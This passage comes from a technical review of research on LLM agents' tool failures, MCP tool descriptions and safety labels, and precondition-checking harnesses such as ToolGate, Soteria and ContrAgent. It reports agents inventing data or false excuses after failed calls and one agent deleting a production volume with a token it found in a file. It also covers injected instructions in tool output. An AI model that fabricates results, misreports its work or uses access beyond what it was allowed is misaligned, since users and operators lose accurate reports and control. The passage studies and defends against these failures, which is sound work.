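When shown only a temporary error, five of the six models in the first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. Qwen3-8B never did. Adding advice to the tool's result raised its retry rate to 8%, and adding a note to the user's request raised it to 100%.

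Deleting the failed call made Llama models much less likely to stop after a permanent error. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the error alone, 2% with the failed call deleted, and 100% with the call kept and the note in a new message. Stronger wording did not help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which called a tool again in all 60 cases despite the instruction "Do not call any tool again." It stopped in 59 of 60 cases when a new user message followed the failed call. For the other models, the two kinds of note worked about equally well on average.

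The researchers then built the last form of the note into the software that runs the model and tried it with a coding agent. In one task, the agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agent wrote a result file with invented data in 5 of 12 runs. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. The experiment covered only two models and six small projects, so the exact rates mean little.

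On ToolMaze, the note raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. A comparison program scored another 17 to 19 points higher, even though it put its advice in the tool's result, which is usually the weaker place. That program received the exact kind of each injected fault, whereas the note software inferred it from the error text and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of errors. Accurate information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the advice appears, and the tool's author is often best placed to supply that information.

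### What an error message should contain

Current tools supply little machine-readable information about why a call failed or how to recover. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) provoked 21 failures on ten MCP servers. The machine-readable fields marked 18 of them as failures, while the other three looked like successes. The fields never gave a specific cause, the item to fix or whether a retry was safe. The accompanying text explained the cause in 19 cases but never covered the safety of a retry. Mehan avoided calls that might do damage, so the sample leaves out half-finished writes, where knowing whether to retry matters most.

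The first priority is to label failed tool calls as failures. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that could not be used to answer the question. With a deployment-style prompt, the model never misled the user when the result had the status "error". When the status was "ok" and the value was replaced by "[REDACTED]", it gave a false answer or a false excuse in 45.3% of cases.

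A message should also tell the agent what it can do instead. In Panthi and Abdelfattah's experiments, a warning without a list of alternative tools did no better than no warning, and restoring the list brought back the gain. More detail about what was wrong made no measurable difference. For the missing folder, a good message might be:

```
status: failed
effect: nothing was written
cause: the folder "reports" does not exist
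next step: create the folder, then repeat this call
safe to repeat: yes
```

The second and last lines matter most for tools that change things. Woo and colleagues warn that advice to retry can duplicate a write or a payment, because a call that timed out may still have gone through. If the tool can't establish whether a payment succeeded, its message should include that fact and name a call to check. They also warn that moving error text into a user message is a security risk, because text from an outside service could contain instructions and would then appear with the user's authority.

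A tool that returns only part of its data should include the total number of records. This change eliminated the missing-data failures in Song and colleagues' medical records tasks. The harness can also help. When Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin its answer with a line declaring the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED", misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. But every tool call in their benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have done well, and the result doesn't show how often the requirement would make agents reject good data.

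### Failures that look like success

Seven of the nine kinds of fault in RetryRealistic return an explicit error. The worst hidden preconditions, when violated, produce a valid-looking result, which agents are much less likely to question. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of runs and a plausible wrong value as a problem in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked. When agents were instructed to check every result, their detection of wrong values stayed at about 60%. Similarly, in RetryRealistic, an instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not with partial data.

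*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes the test that comes closest to a write that silently fails. An airline's booking tool discards a change to a reservation but returns "status: success". Agents relied on this false message in 101 of 141 runs. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation back before using the result in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read it back and was misled in all 30. The researchers then repeated the test on four models, including these two, after removing an interface cue that had encouraged agents to look at the reservation again. In all 115 runs, the agent failed to check in time and relied on the false message, so even Luna's earlier checking depended on the cue.

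In all these tests something is wrong with the tool's result, which a careful agent could notice. By contrast, a message from the backup tool `prune` that it deleted nine files would be correct, and an agent that listed the folder afterwards would discover the loss too late to prevent it. Fault-injection tests also mostly don't count such losses, because they run in disposable environments and mostly grade the final answer or whether the agent completed the task. Because researchers cause the faults themselves, the results do not measure how often agents encounter them in ordinary use.

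Injected faults may also be easier to detect than natural ones. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector caught about 80% of ToolMaze's hidden faults but 46% of faults modelled on real incidents. The incidents came from Wu (2026), *When Errors Become Narratives*, which describes 22 silent failures in a personal assistant that had been running since March. In one, the text of a failed web request ended up in the assistant's notes, and the model turned it into a confident report on a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face. A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. This comparison is somewhat biased against the tests, because Wu counted only failures they had missed.

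The longest of these failures was a backup that did not work for 60 days because macOS was refusing it access to the disk. The tools Wu used to investigate were also refused access, and the empty results they returned were recorded as normal.

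## Tool descriptions: what they leave out and whether they can be repaired

Noticing a failure after a tool call is too late if the call deleted something. The agent receives the tool description before the call, so the description is the obvious place to state preconditions. Few MCP tool descriptions include them, and recent studies have measured what is missing from descriptions and how much adding it helps.

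### What a description has room for

The current version of MCP came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the page of the specification that covers tools, lists the parts of a tool definition. Besides the name, text and parameter schema, the author can include a schema for the result and a set of labels. A definition of the backup tool `prune` might look like this:

```json
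{
  "name": "prune",
  "description": "Delete old files, keeping the last n.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "files": {"type": "array", "items": {"type": "string"}},
      "n": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1}
    },
    "required": ["files", "n"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
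  }
}
```

| Part | What it can express about preconditions | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Anything the author can put into words | Nobody |
| Parameter schema | The form of each parameter, such as *n* ≥ 1 | The server that runs the tool |
| Result schema | The form of the result, which a later call may depend on | The agent's harness, ideally |
| Labels | Four yes-or-no facts about the tool's effects | Nobody |

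The format has no field for the state that a tool requires. If the author of `prune` wants callers to sort the list, the only place for that is the description:

```
Deletes every file on the list except the last n. Sort the list from
oldest to newest first, because the tool does not check the order.
Deleted files cannot be restored.
```

With this text, the agent would probably have kept the three newest backups, provided it could look up the files' dates and followed the instruction. The agents in WildAGTEval did not always follow such instructions.

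The description also has to reach the model. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that MCP does not specify how much of a tool's definition a harness must show to the model. In practice, harnesses include the full schemas, which leaves less room for the task. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025), developers complained that tools failed because their descriptions were too long, and that MCP instructions took up 40% of prompts of about 11,700 tokens. Documenting every precondition adds to this problem by making descriptions longer.

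The July version makes one kind of precondition easier to see. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions, which let a server keep information from earlier calls on the same connection. A server that needs to keep information now returns an identifier, called a handle, and later calls pass it back as a parameter. In the specification's example, `create_basket` returns the handle `bsk_a1b2c3`, and `add_item` takes a `basket_id`. An agent can tell from the schema of `add_item` that the tool needs an existing basket. The specification also advises authors to state the handle's lifetime in the description of the tool that creates it, such as that baskets expire after 24 hours without use.

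Under the same version, a server must not change its list of tools as a side effect of earlier calls, so only the harness can hide `read` until `open` has succeeded. Handles also cover only state that the server created, so an agent cannot learn from a handle whether a storage volume holds customer data.

### Labels for dangerous tools

MCP has had labels for a tool's behaviour since March 2025. A post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four that matter and what a harness should assume if the author leaves them out:

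| Label | Question | If missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything as it was? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it destroy things, and not just add them? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is a second identical call harmless? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside systems, such as the web? | Yes |

By default, a tool without labels is treated as destructive and unsafe to repeat. A harness might use the labels to run a read-only tool without asking the user, ask before running a destructive one, and repeat a failed call only if the tool is idempotent.

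Under the specification, harnesses are to treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's author writes the labels and nothing verifies them, so a malicious or careless author can label a file-deleting tool read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, asked during the original review how a harness could use information it cannot trust. The reviewers compromised by calling every label a hint and leaving each harness to decide how much weight to give it. The Model Context Protocol post sensibly recommends that any safeguard that works only when a label is true be enforced in software instead.

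But even truthful labels would have helped little in the cases described earlier. The labels on `prune` are all correct, but none of them concerns the order of the list. `terraform destroy` would be labelled destructive whichever state file is in the folder. Railway's `volumeDelete` would have the same label before and after Railway added the 48-hour waiting period, because no label shows whether a deletion can be undone. `prisma migrate diff` might well have been labelled read-only, since its purpose is to compare two structures, and a harness that trusted that label would have let the agent empty the production database without asking.

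An idempotence label also doesn't guarantee that a call is safe to retry. If an agent sets a price to 5, loses the connection and sends the same call again, the second call is harmless only if nobody changed the price in between.

Many servers have no labels at all, so a harness that follows the defaults has to ask about every call, even harmless ones. In March 2026 no MCP client showed the labels in its approval prompts. GitHub's server has a mode that offers only read-only tools, and about 17% of its users turn it on. A working group was considering five proposals for new labels and whether a server should work out some labels at run time. Run-time labels seem the most promising for hidden preconditions, because a label computed for a particular call could depend on which database the call would empty.

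### How many descriptions have flaws

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 856 tools from 103 MCP servers taken from four earlier benchmark studies. ("Smell" is programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality that is not itself a bug.) Organizations such as GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft maintained 23 of the servers, and independent developers maintained the rest.

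To decide what a good description contains, the researchers read Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources, including tutorials, blog posts and Reddit discussions. They settled on six components: the tool's purpose, guidelines on when and how to use it, its limitations, an explanation of its parameters, examples, and sufficient length. Three small language models, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B, scored each component from 1 to 5, and an average below 3 counted as a flaw. Their scores agreed well for every component except examples, where agreement was moderate.

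By this standard, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw. The purpose was unclear in 56%, and 89.3% lacked guidelines on use. The full description of PayPal's tool for creating an invoice was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." The official servers did no better than the others.

The 97% figure includes every description with at least one weak component, and some of the components matter little. The researchers later found that leaving out the examples made no significant difference to how well agents did. The figure therefore does not mean that 97% of tools have a dangerous hidden precondition.

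It also doesn't put an upper limit on how many do, because the judges scored the text without testing whether it was complete. A description of `prune` that warned at length about folders and file permissions could get full marks for limitations without mentioning the order of the list. Limitations are the component closest to a precondition, but advice on writing descriptions mentions them least. Only two of the 15 additional sources recommended including them, compared with nine for the purpose and eight for the parameters.

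Tool authors have little incentive to be candid, either. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a second study of MCP descriptions, let models choose between servers that did the same job. A server whose description met the study's standard was chosen 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues) found that editing only a tool's description could drastically increase how often models used it. The preferred descriptions in *From Docs to Descriptions* were clearer, which is good for everyone, but an author competing for calls may hesitate to add that the tool deletes files permanently.

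### Rewriting them

Hasan and colleagues then rewrote the descriptions of the 202 tools in MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the first version. Without output from real calls, a model would have to invent examples and some of the limitations, so the researchers also ran each tool on at least one request that should work and one that should fail, and gave the model the logs.

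Four models attempted the tasks with the new descriptions:

| Model | Tasks solved, before → after | Average steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% → 29.4% | 5.2 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% → 26.0% | 7.8 → 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% → 25.3% | 7.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% → 21.2% | 9.5 → 7.0 |

The median gain was 5.85 percentage points, and the number of steps rose by a median of 67%. The researchers also compared results for each model in each of the six areas, 24 combinations in all. Success rose in 13, fell in four and did not change in six. GLM-4.5 could not run the remaining one.

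In these comparisons, the "before" figures for the first three models come from the benchmark's original publication, because running the whole benchmark once costs between $75 and $600. The researchers had also switched to a different web search tool, and two of the four declines were in web search, so the new descriptions may not have caused those two. Only Qwen3-Next ran under the same conditions both times. Its gain of 5.6 points was statistically significant, and it took fewer steps than before. But it was also the only model given a shortened version of the new descriptions, without parameter explanations or examples, because its context window was smaller. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain in success than for the increase in steps.

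More than half of the additional successes were in finance, which has about a sixth of the tasks. A tool for historical share prices may help explain why. To get prices through a given day, the caller has to set the end date to the following day. A caller who doesn't know this gets correct prices for the wrong period and no error. Including this previously unstated precondition in the new guidelines helped.

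The same tool shows how a rewrite can do harm. GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% of the tasks when it received only the purpose and guidelines of each finance tool, 57.5% with the complete new descriptions, and 40% with the original ones. The researchers traced part of the difference between the two new versions to the limitations that GPT-4.1-mini had written, which included the sentence "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1-mini had passed a conflict in the original text on to the agent instead of resolving it. No combination of components was best in every case, and on navigation tasks GPT-4.1 did best with all of them included.

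### Missing text and wrong text

If a rewrite can introduce errors, it matters whether a wrong description does more damage than an incomplete one. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, tested this by spoiling one thing at a time. They began with 600 runs per model in which the agent had filled in a tool's parameters correctly, and repeated them with 15 kinds of change to the tool's documentation, the user's request or the results of earlier calls. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent then used a value that did not fit the task:

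| Change | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-Plus | ToolLLaMA-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field names in results respelled | 19.0% | 20.2% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Descriptions of required parameters removed | 19.0% | 15.8% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| Descriptions replaced with another tool's | 27.8% | 26.0% | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| Wrong data types given for parameters | 46.0% | 49.0% | 14.2% | 37.8% |
| First detail removed from the user's request | 58.2% | 51.3% | 41.7% | 55.2% |

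Xiong and colleagues published no control run without a change, but respelling a field name, such as `user_id` as `userId`, should hardly matter, so the first row gives a rough idea of how often the models made errors anyway. Compared with that baseline, removing the descriptions barely changed the values that three of the four models chose. Mostly, it made the models omit parameters, which GPT-4o-mini did in 15.3% of runs, up from 5.2%. Wrong descriptions did more damage than missing ones with every model, and wrong data types did the most.

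An omitted parameter often produces an error, but a wrong value may not. A tool author who is unsure of a precondition should therefore probably leave it out of the description or mark it as uncertain, and anyone who has a model rewrite descriptions should check the result.

Missing details in the user's request had the largest effect, and the agents usually made them up. They coped if the request still contained the information in another form, such as the word "Japanese" after the language code "ja" was removed. Damaged results from earlier calls mattered least. When the researchers corrupted their format, GPT-4o-mini left out parameters more often (9.5%), but none of the models chose unsuitable values much more often than in the first row.

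All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones surely make fewer of these errors. The study also covers only the values passed in a call. It does not test what happens when a description omits the state a tool requires, and an agent can't detect that omission by looking at the parameters.

### Finding preconditions by trying the tool

Experiments can reveal preconditions that nobody has written down. Hasan and colleagues did this on a small scale. In one test, they requested a single day from the share price tool, using the same start and end date, and got an empty result. They could then document that the two dates have to differ.

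ToolFuzz, by Milev, Balunović and colleagues (2025), automates the search for gaps in tool documentation. It first uses fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, to find arguments that crash the tool. A language model then writes ordinary user requests that could lead to those arguments, and an agent given the tool's documentation tries to answer them. If the agent makes the call that crashes, the documentation was not clear enough to prevent it. To find wrong answers that occur without a crash, ToolFuzz words the same request in several ways and checks whether the answers disagree. On 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 custom ones, it found about 20 times as many failing requests as prompting a model to think of some.

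DRAFT, which Qu, Dai and colleagues introduced in *From Exploration to Mastery* (2024), repairs tool documentation in repeated rounds. In each round, one model writes a request and calls the tool, a second compares the result with the documentation and suggests changes, and a third rewrites the documentation. DRAFT rejects new requests that are too similar to earlier ones, and it stops when the text hardly changes between rounds. Agents used the tools more successfully with the rewritten documentation, including agents running on models that were not used in the rewriting. A related method, Play2Prompt, first finds calls that succeed and then writes the user requests they would answer, which yields examples known to work.

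Experimenting with a tool is unsafe when its effects are permanent. To learn by experiment that `volumeDelete` skips the waiting period, a tester has to delete a volume. Testers can use a disposable copy if it is separate from production, but the agent at PocketOS was wrong about that separation. A copy can also behave differently from the original. A test account contains no customer data, so experiments there won't reveal that a volume with customer data needs special care.

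Experiments also miss conditions that rarely fail. A test of `prune` on five backups would pass because the fault appears only with ten or more, and even then the tester would notice it only by comparing the surviving files with their dates. Similarly, the many successful flights of Ariane 4 did not expose the unstated precondition in its software.

Finally, experiments can't show which of a tool's behaviours its author guarantees. A method like DRAFT might well document that `list_files` returns names in alphabetical order, and agents would then rely on that order even though it is accidental, as users' programs did with Hadoop's sorted listings. A rewritten description should therefore separate observed behaviour from guarantees, which only the tool's author can confirm.

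### An attempt at a standard

A more direct approach is to tell authors what to write. *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026) attempts this. It is an Internet-Draft by Madhava Gaikwad, an independent author, and follows the working-document format of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's standards. The draft addresses companies that run web APIs because many MCP servers are generated automatically from an API's machine-readable description, and the resulting tool lacks whatever that description omits. A warning that appears only in a guide for human readers, like Railway's 48-hour window, never reaches the agent.

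Gaikwad prefers fields to sentences, because models follow an instruction like "call this carefully" unevenly. Several of the recommendations would have made a hidden precondition from earlier cases visible, or its violation less harmful:

| Recommendation | Where it would have helped |
|---|---|
| Return lists in a stable, documented order | `list_files`, whose order `prune` depends on |
| Document the states in which an operation works | The light that has to be on before its colour can change |
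| Return an amount of money with its currency | The orbiter's impulse figures, if applied to physical units |
| Offer a preview of large or irreversible changes | `prune` and `terraform destroy` |
| Mark operations that cannot be undone | `volumeDelete` before Railway's change |
| Accept a key that makes a repeated request harmless | A payment that timed out but may have gone through |

The preview is probably the most valuable of these. Like `terraform plan`, it can reveal a mistake even if nobody thought of the precondition.

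Gaikwad also asks for short summaries that distinguish similar operations, advice on when not to use each one, errors with a field showing whether a retry can work, and small responses. Providers should not change what an operation does while keeping its name. Railway made this kind of change when it turned `volumeDelete` into a delayed deletion.

The recommendations are hard to follow, even in the draft that makes them. Gaikwad lists "Creates a task" as a typical bad description for `create_task` because it adds nothing to the name. Yet the draft's example of a well-designed tool has the description "Create a task in a project." Gaikwad explains beside it that a full version should also mention that the tool notifies the person assigned to the task, and that the example is short to save space. People who write descriptions for real tools are under the same pressure to be brief.

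The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and it has no official standing. It does not belong to any of the IETF's publication streams, and it is informational, so APIs do not have to follow it. It expires on 1 January 2027 unless Gaikwad renews it. An earlier draft by other authors, *API Discovery for AI Agents* (2025), covered how agents find and understand APIs and was due to expire in April 2026.

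A provider that adopts every recommendation in Gaikwad's draft must still decide which operations are risky, how long a repeated request stays harmless and which states to document. The draft also doesn't standardize field names or the way to request a preview. One API may call its retry field `retryable` and another `can_retry`, and one may use a request header for previews where another uses a parameter. A harness therefore can't request previews the same way everywhere, and an agent has to learn each API's conventions from its description. The draft doesn't cover identity and permissions, though Gaikwad warns against using a single fixed credential for a whole API, the kind PocketOS had stored in a file.

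## Software that checks preconditions before a tool call runs

However good a tool description is, the agent still has to act on it, and agents sometimes skip rules they have read. An operator can instead put a program between the agent and its tools. The program holds a contract for each tool, receives every call and passes on only those whose precondition holds. Unlike the type checks that could have caught Mars Climate Orbiter's missing conversion, it runs while the agent works and tests actual values. In outline:

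```
handle(tool, arguments):
    contract = contracts[tool]
    facts = recorded facts, plus any that can be looked up now

    if contract.precondition(facts, arguments) is not true:
        return "blocked", with the clause that failed

    result = run(tool, arguments)

    if contract.postcondition(facts, arguments, result) is not true:
        return "the tool ran, but its result failed the check"

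    add what the result established to the recorded facts
    return result
```

A failed precondition check stops the tool before it has done anything. A check on the result runs after the tool has acted, and withholding the result does not undo the tool's effects. That hardly matters for a search, but only a precondition check can prevent the damage from a wrong deletion.

### ToolGate

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built such a system, *ToolGate*, on Hoare's triples. ToolGate stores known information as a list of entries, each with a key, a value and a type. If a user asks about today's weather in New York, the list starts with the question, the location and the date. A precondition is a true-or-false test on this list, and a postcondition tests the list together with the tool's result. Only a result that passes the postcondition can add entries to the list.

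The model describes the tool it needs, and ToolGate retrieves up to ten candidates. ToolGate skips any candidate whose precondition fails. When a precondition holds, it generates the arguments, runs the tool and tests the result. If the result fails, ToolGate discards it, sets the tool aside and tries another candidate. If no candidate succeeds, the run fails.

In the paper's weather example, the first service returns a temperature of 72 degrees and "sunny". Its postcondition also requires the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the result and calls a second service, which includes it. The user had only asked what the weather was like, so the first answer would have been enough. The retry causes only a short delay here, but if a payment tool's receipt lacked a required field, the first call would already have taken the money and the second might take it again. ToolGate's prompt also includes an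 instruction to be "persistent and creative in finding alternative solutions" when a tool fails, which is sensible for searches but dangerous when an agent has just failed to delete something.

The published contracts are simple. For example, the weather tool requires a location in the list, and a video search requires a query. Liu and colleagues say they extracted information from the tools' official documentation, but they don't say whether people or a model wrote the contracts. One of their two benchmarks, ToolBench, has more than 16,000 APIs, so a model probably wrote most of the contracts. Contracts based on documentation will lack any precondition that the documentation omits.

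They compared ToolGate with five other ways of planning tool calls, using four models. These are GPT-5.2's average success rates on three areas of MCP-Universe (navigation, code repositories and finance):

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| ReAct, the basic loop | 36.0% |
| DFSDT, which backs up after an error and tries another path | 38.3% |
| ToolChain*, the best of the other methods | 51.5% |
| ToolGate without any contract checks | 37.6% |
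| ToolGate without postconditions | 46.2% |
| ToolGate without preconditions | 52.5% |
| ToolGate | 57.0% |

ToolGate beat ToolChain* by only two of the 33 repository tasks and two of the 40 finance tasks, but it was also ahead in all three areas with the other three models. Removing the postconditions hurt performance more than removing the preconditions, which is consistent with how the benchmark is scored. It counts finished tasks, so noticing a useless result can raise a system's score, but preventing a harmful deletion does not.

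On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 29.4% of all tool calls:

- Preconditions accounted for 17.6%. Most of these calls had invented values (8.4%) or the wrong format (5.1%), and only 4.1% lacked some earlier step or permission.
- Postconditions accounted for 11.8%, about half of them empty results that had arrived with a success code.

Only the 4.1% concerns hidden preconditions about state. The analysis also attributes catching an invented file ID to ToolGate's precondition test, but in the published algorithm ToolGate runs that test before it generates the arguments, so the test could not catch the invented ID. The order matters for a deletion because the precondition depends on which object the agent has named.

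Liu and colleagues did not measure how many of the rejected calls were harmless. Since success rose, the rejections must have helped on balance, but the weather example suggests that some were unnecessary.

### Rules that describe the danger

A ToolGate contract describes when a call is allowed. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, took the opposite approach, with rules that describe when a call is dangerous. A rule for a deletion tool might look like this:

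```
rule @protect_live_volumes
trigger delete_volume
check !is_in_staging
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is an event, such as a call the agent is about to make. The check is a condition that a programmer writes as a short function. The response can be to stop, ask the user, have the model reconsider, or take a fixed action, such as increasing a self-driving car's following distance. A call that matches no rule goes ahead.

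Wang and colleagues wrote the rules for their main experiments by hand, using the test collections' own descriptions of each risk. This is close to the best case, since they knew in advance what could go wrong. On 750 risky programming requests, the agent planned to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. In two of the 25 categories, the agent's 58 programs turned out not to contain the requested fault. Excluding these, the rules flagged 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and judged 17% of them harmless.

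In a test with a household robot, the rules prevented every dangerous task but also reduced the share of safe tasks completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. The checks took milliseconds.

AgentSpec rules mostly check the current situation. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a later system, rules can also refer to earlier calls. For instance, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only if an earlier call has confirmed that the customer has not yet flown any part of it. Soteria also has the model write a plan before it calls any tool, and a program verifier checks the plan against the rules. If a call is blocked later, the plan shows the agent what it can do instead. A model drafted the 98 rules, and the researchers checked and corrected them, which took a few hours for each of three benchmarks.

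No Soteria run broke a rule, but that is by design, because Soteria enforces the same rules that He and colleagues used to count violations. The completion rates are more informative. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria raised the share of airline tasks completed from 64% to 88%. Much of the benefit in customer service probably came from the plan. Without it, Opus often looked up everything it needed for a retail order and then transferred the customer to a human.

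With Soteria, agents completed 8 of 43 tasks involving files, documents and terminals, down from 13 without it. The agent had broken a rule in eight of the original 13, but one of the rules requires it to read a file back after writing it, and skipping that step can be harmless. He et al. do not report how many harmless calls Soteria blocked, so it is unclear how many of the lost tasks it stopped without good reason.

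They also translated their rules into AgentSpec's format. With Opus, AgentSpec let through 7 violations in 50 airline tasks and 30 in the 43 file tasks. Its format has no direct way to require a later step, such as reading the file back. But they were a rival team, and AgentSpec's developers might have written a better translation.

### A contract for deleting a volume

Suppose a company wants an agent to remove unused test disks and gives it a tool called `delete_volume`. The operator writes this contract:

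```
delete_volume(volume_id)

requires
    the volume exists only in the staging environment
    a backup less than 24 hours old exists somewhere else
    no service is attached to the volume
ensures
    the volume is gone, and every other volume is still there
```

Software can test parts of this, with some gaps:

| Clause | How to test it | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staging only | Ask the provider for the environment of every instance of the volume | A test volume that has started serving customers |
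| Recent backup elsewhere | Read the log of the backup program | A backup that cannot be restored |
| No service attached | Ask the provider for the attached services | A live volume that someone has detached for an hour to move it |

If the provider doesn't record environments, the operator might infer them from names, which can be unreliable. One of Soteria's rules forbids deleting resources in any namespace (a named section of a cluster) whose name contains "prod". This rule would protect `production`, but it would also block deletions in `product-tests` and allow them in `live`.

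The backup clause is the hardest to check because it depends on facts that the volume tool does not expose. The provider can list its own backups, but these may be deleted with the volume, as they were at PocketOS, and the list omits copies held by other companies. The checking program therefore needs permission to read a second source, such as the backup log. Alternatively, it can copy the volume elsewhere before each deletion, which takes longer but ensures that a backup exists.

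The postcondition can also become outdated when the provider changes how a call behaves. If the provider introduces a soft delete, the volume may stay on the list for two days, and the check will report a failure after a successful call. *ToolContractGate* (2026) addresses such changes by tying each contract to an approved version of the API's description. But Railway changed what `volumeDelete` did without updating its description, so comparing descriptions would not have revealed the change.

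A contract applies only to calls that go through the checking program. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway's API with a token it had found in a file. To enforce the contract on such an agent, the operator would also have to ensure that only the checking program could use the provider's credentials.

### Between the check and the deletion

A precondition can hold during the test and fail a moment later:

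```
12:00:00  the program confirms that no service is attached
12:00:01  a colleague attaches the volume to the live shop
12:00:02  the program sends the deletion
```

A precondition can stop holding between the check and the tool call, which security researchers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied this flaw in agents, using tasks in which one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it not having changed. It tested rewriting the prompt, monitoring the state for changes, and fusing tools so that less could happen between check and use. According to a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three measures together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%.

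The gap between checking a precondition and making the call is long when the agent does the checking, because the model has to reason before it acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), on agents that use web browsers, puts the delay at seconds or more and recommends checking for relevant changes immediately before each action. A program that looks up live facts just before sending the call can usually shorten the gap to well under a second.

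ToolGate's design can make the gap much longer, because it checks recorded facts and only its own accepted results change the record. If it recorded at noon that a volume had no service attached, that record will remain at three o'clock even if a colleague has attached one since. Operators who reuse recorded facts should give each one an expiry time, which should be short if other people can change the fact.

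Only the provider can completely close the gap between the check and the deletion, for instance by refusing to delete the volume if its version number has changed since the check. This would protect against a colleague attaching a service in the meantime, provided that attaching one changes the version number. It would not protect against the loss of the backup, which is in another system and could be deleted after the check without changing the volume. To prevent that, the checking program would have to lock the backup against deletion first, if the storage system allows it.

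### Preconditions that nobody wrote down

The main objection to all these systems is that a contract covers only the preconditions someone has thought of. A contract for the backup tool `prune` could require that every file on the list exists and that *n* is at least 1, but the call that deletes the three newest backups meets both conditions. The same objection came up in the dispute over whether a contract would have saved Ariane 5.

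*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) provides the best measurement of this problem. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo tested ContrAgent, a system in which a model drafts contracts and people review them, on customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that ended correctly, with the action not carried out, from 32% to 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed hardly changed, going from 91% to 90%.

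Xiao and colleagues also replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had done something forbidden, and the contracts caught 75.1% of them. To test whether ContrAgent was misreading the records, the researchers corrected the most influential fact it read from them, which raised the figure only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to gaps in what the contracts covered. For 19 of the 23 models, false alarms occurred in under 1% of safe runs. The benchmark supplies its procedures in full, so the gaps would probably be larger at a company where some rules are unwritten.

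Some gaps are deliberate. For another benchmark, Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for the 37 rules that software could check from the names, arguments and order of the calls. They left out rules that depended on facts in the company's database, because the checking program could not test them.

Records of past runs can supply some of the preconditions and effects that a tool's documentation leaves out. *Contract2Tool* uses both documentation and records of earlier calls to infer a contract for each tool, stating what it requires and what it produces. It then shows the agent only the tools whose requirements are met. Using both sources, Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced 77% of the reference contracts exactly. Agents completed 98% of tasks with the inferred contracts, 99% with the reference contracts, and 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. Without the records, contracts based on documentation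 alone would have left the agent with no available tool in 7.8% of steps, partly because a calendar search was described as returning a list of events when the next tool needed the ID of a particular event.

The tools in this experiment were invented, though, and the records came mostly from the benchmark's own correct solutions. A successful run shows what was true before a call but not which of those facts the call depended on. Successful runs, like experiments with a tool, also don't reveal conditions that rarely fail, such as the date order that `prune` needs. *AutoSpec* (2026) refines safety rules using runs labelled safe or unsafe, which helps with failures that have already happened. To learn from an irreversible deletion this way, someone must first lose the data or reproduce the accident on a disposable copy.

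Xiao and colleagues also learned contracts from recorded attacks, in which text planted in a tool's output was meant to misdirect the agent. Without contracts, 18.0% of the attacks succeeded. Contracts written without knowledge of the attacks cut this to 5.3%, and the learned ones cut it to 1.7%. But the researchers tested the learned contracts on the same attacks they were learned from, so the 1.7% is weak evidence of how well they would stop new attacks.

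Models can also draft contracts from a description of the task, and estimates of how often they get them wrong vary widely:

- In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), 67% to 81% of model-written contracts for short programming problems were sound, depending on the model and prompt. Between a fifth and a third were therefore wrong.
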